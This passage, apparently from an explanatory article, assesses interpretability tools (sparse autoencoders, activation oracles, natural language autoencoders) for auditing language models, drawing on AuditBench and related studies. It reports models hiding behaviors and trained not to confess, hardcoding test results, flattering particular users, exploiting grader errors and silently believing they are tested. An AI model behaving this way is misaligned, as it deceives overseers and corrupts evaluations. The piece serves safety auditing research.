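In another case, the explainer's output could easily have caused a false alarm. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations included references to deception, which an auditor searching for that word might have reported as a plan to deceive. But the references occurred only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the auditors concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy.

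They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE latent contributed to an output. The graph indicated that the model had computed the answer before calling the tool, and that this earlier answer contributed more to the output than the tool's result did. The check still depends partly on labeling, because a reader of the graph has to know what latents such as "ends in 91" respond to.

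The hardest claim to check was that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and had a grader model look for references to testing. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one explanation contained such a reference. By this measure, more than 5 percent of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. As a control, they applied the measure to 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. It flagged 2 (4 percent), and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

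With only 50 transcripts, the true rate of such flags could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so a rate just above 5 percent in an evaluation shows little. The counting rule also magnifies rare errors. If one explanation in 1,000 falsely mentioned a test, and errors were independent, an auditor who read 50 tokens per transcript would flag about 5 percent of transcripts, and one who read 500 would flag 39 percent. Rates are comparable only when auditors read the same number of tokens per transcript.

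The better evidence comes from changing the conditions. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model toward believing it was being tested and fell when they steered it away from that belief. Making prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested. The measure was also too low on a blackmail scenario, where it showed less awareness than the model expressed in words, probably because the 50 tokens usually missed the short passage where the model mentioned being tested.

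Researchers can't check what Opus 4.6 believed, but they can build a model whose beliefs they can roughly check. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. The best activation-oracle method had a median AUROC of 0.632 over four sets of prompts, and the best result from any tool was 0.717. On one set, none of these tools did clearly better than chance. The researchers chose the best oracle method after seeing the results, so the 0.632 is probably somewhat too high.

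Donnelly and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, and the sign is a trained stand-in for belief, so their result does not contradict the Opus 4.6 findings. But it is a reason not to accuse a model based on one explanation of one transcript.

### Activation oracles on safety tasks

Auditors can ask an activation oracle direct questions, which makes its false answers more tempting to accept. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the released oracles on tasks that resemble audit work. They questioned an oracle at 77 points in 33 solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote to problems in mathematics, physics and logic. A judge model classed 49.4 percent of the answers as vague or generic. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any mathematics problem. Such an answer contains nothing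 an auditor can check, but it can seem to confirm whatever the auditor already suspects.

Specific answers were often wrong. During a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens. An auditor can easily spot this error by reading the problem, but would have no text to compare with an answer about a hidden motive.

One experiment measured the rate of false alarms. The researchers wrote pairs of puzzles, one complete and one lacking a necessary fact, and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. They probed 54 short, neutral passages that could occur in a solution to either puzzle.

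| Puzzle | Passage probed | Share of "missing information" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | As the model wrote it | 59% |
| Incomplete | As the model wrote it | 78% |
| Incomplete | Same words as for the complete puzzle | 57% |

The oracle named the missing fact at most once in 54 attempts. It said "yes" for 78 percent of the puzzles that lacked a fact and 59 percent of the complete ones. Even if that difference were real, a "yes" would be weak evidence. If one puzzle in 20 lacked a fact, a "yes" would raise the chance that a puzzle was incomplete only from 5 to 6.5 percent. The difference also disappeared when the wording was the same, which suggests that the oracle was responding to nearby text rather than to the model's confusion.

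Jakkli and colleagues also tested whether the oracle could detect when a user's stated preference had influenced an answer. It separated influenced from uninfluenced reasoning with an AUROC of at most 0.60. A simple classifier on the same activations reached 0.77, but that figure is too high because they tested the classifier on its own training data.

These results may understate what oracles can do. The oracle's bias toward "No" showed that an answer can be useless even when the scores behind it carry information. Bauer and colleagues add that an oracle needs enough activations. When the original oracle was asked why a model was about to change its approach, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with one token's activation. With the last 50 tokens' activations they averaged 2.10, which was better than the score of a model that had only the text.

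A correct answer can also mislead if it did not come from the activations. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about politically censored topics on which some Chinese models give false answers. The oracle did as well or better without activations, because it is built from a Qwen model and had already learned the facts. The conference version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends comparing answers with and without activations as a standard check, which takes an auditor one extra question. If the oracle gives the same answer without the activations, the answer is not evidence about the model under audit.

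### Whether the tools help find planted behaviors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive test of audit tools, consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess to the behavior, using a weaker or a stronger method.

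The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. Each combination of tool and audited model had 16 runs.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Using a second model to write many text openings for the target to continue raised the rate to 58.0 percent. This was one of the best tools, none of which involved activations. Tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, which were taught with documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models given the stronger version of that training, these tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

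The SAE tool had a form of abstention built in. It collected the 50 most active latents at each token of 50 generic prompts, and a language model discarded tokens where the latents' labels had no common theme. The tool still gave little benefit on any group, though it did help with one model that was biased against regulating AI. Labels about AI governance led the agent to ask that model about specific policies, and the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the prompting tools.

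True labels did not always help either. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE tool showed relevant labels about competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

The closest thing to a measurement of the harm from false information comes from a tool that steers the model toward honesty. Steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent, 13 points lower than with chat alone. The false confessions may not explain the whole drop, because an extra tool can distract an agent even when its information is accurate. For example, agents that read summaries of earlier test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and succeeded 30.9 percent of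 the time.

In a separate test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents had to find the single motive behind dozens of odd habits in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The motive was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. According to the news site The Decoder, agents with a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data found the motive in 12 percent of runs, while agents limited to conversation or SAEs almost never did. SAE latents pointed to individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not to the motive.

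The autoencoder's output also depended on the layer it was trained on. Output from one trained just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive, while output from others trained two-thirds of the way through described particular habits but not what connected them. An auditor who had used only the later layer could have been reassured because no motive appeared.

No study appears to have directly measured how much false labels harm a safety audit. *AuditBench* does not measure this because it does not penalize an agent for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Every model it tested also had a planted behavior, so it could not show how often agents report one where none exists. A direct test would give the same agents the same SAE with its original labels, with shuffled labels, and with the doubtful labels withheld. It would include unmodified models and count false positives as well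 as missed behaviors.

### How rare dangers change the odds

Without such a measurement, we can use an invented example to show how the errors add up. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, of which 20 matter to an audit. The labels correctly flag 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag only 0.5 percent of the other 16,364, or about 82. Of the 98 flagged latents, only 16, or about one in six, would matter to the audit.

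Now suppose the explainer abstains when in doubt. This removes three-quarters of the false flags but also 4 of the true ones.

| | Every latent labeled | With abstention |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 16 | 12 |
| False flags | about 82 | about 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 37% |
| Latents missed | 4 | 8 |

Whether abstention helps depends on how many flags the auditors have time to check. If they can check only 30, picked at random, they will find about 5 of the important latents without abstention and 11 with it. If they can check all 98, abstention spares them about 62 useless checks but makes them miss 4 important latents they would have found. That is worthwhile only if missing an important latent is less than about 15 times as bad as checking a false flag. In a safety audit it may well be far worse, and under Chow's rule, the more harm abstaining does, the more the explainer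 should label.

The auditors can avoid most of this conflict by giving latents a lower priority when the explainer abstains. In the example, about 66 latents lost their flags, and 4 of them matter. That is about one in 16, compared with about one in 4,000 among latents that were never flagged. A withheld label that names a danger is therefore still a useful clue, and auditors should check these latents after the confident flags, which they can do only if the pipeline keeps withheld labels.

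### What abstention can hide

An explainer may also decline to label a component that contributes to the behavior the auditors are looking for, because a component can affect what a model does without having a meaning that fits in a short phrase.

DeLeeuw and colleagues offer some evidence that unlabeled components can be useful. They ran 149 prompts about insider trading through a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and sorted the responses by whether the model made the illegal trade, found it without making it, or refused. They then plotted the activations of about 65,000 unlabeled SAE latents. Responses in which the model made the trade formed groups separate from the refusals. An audit that ignored every unlabeled latent would have missed this difference.

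However, the prompts differed in wording, so the groups may partly reflect differences in what the model read. The researchers also did not test whether the pattern predicts responses to new prompts. Nobody had supplied labels for these latents, so the result does not show which ones an explainer would have declined to label. In a smaller model with labeled latents, one of the latents that best separated the two kinds of response was labeled "Quantity fields in structured data", so nobody searching for fraud would have looked at it.

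Training an explainer to avoid errors can also make it less useful for audits. Bazzani and Mossing trained natural language autoencoders for 500 steps, then added 50 steps in which a judge model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalized verifiably false ones. The explanations became substantially more accurate, and most other test results did not clearly get worse, but the explainer became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had injected into the activations. This matters because auditors are often looking for unexpected concepts.

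With the same reward applied throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The same fault made half of the oracle's answers unusable for Jakkli and colleagues. A vague answer is a kind of abstention, but auditors can't count it as one, so "no pattern found" is more useful to them than a sentence that could describe anything.

### Checks that do not depend on the label

A random sample of the unlabeled components can show that few of them matter, but it will probably miss the few that do. Each of Kim and colleagues' experts called about 7,000 latents noisy. If that many latents have no label and 4 of them matter, a random sample of 300 has only a 16 percent chance of including even one of the 4. Even if the auditors find none that matter in the sample, nearly 70 of the unlabeled latents could still matter.

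It is more efficient to let the model's behavior choose the sample. DeLeeuw and colleagues ranked latents by the difference in their average activation between the two kinds of response:

$$d_i = \lvert \bar{a}_i^{\text{trade}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{refuse}} \rvert.$$

An auditor can do the same with suspicious and ordinary transcripts, matched as closely as possible in topic and length, and read the excerpts for the highest-ranked latents, labeled or not. The auditor can also use attribution graphs to rank latents by their estimated effect on a particular output, without using labels.

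Changing a component and observing how the model's output changes can reveal a false label. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the latent labeled for exposure to hazards, the model also avoided the word "exposure" in a sentence about photography, which showed that the label was wrong.

Explanations from an autoencoder allow a similar test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The explanations mentioned the reward, although the model did not. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, as in the test that replaced a rabbit with a mouse. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind.

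That comparison with a random change is essential because a large enough change in any direction can alter the output. The original behavior was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. If turning down a "deception" latent does not stop a model from lying, the label may be false, or other latents may be enough to produce the lie.

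In the *AuditBench* runs where the SAE tool helped, the agent got a topic from the tool's labels and then found the bias in the model's answers. An auditor should likewise use a label to decide what to ask and base the accusation on what the model does. Sheshadri and colleagues also show that this check can miss a behavior. One of their models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Chat alone rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that use activations helped. The agent found the behavior reliably only with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies.
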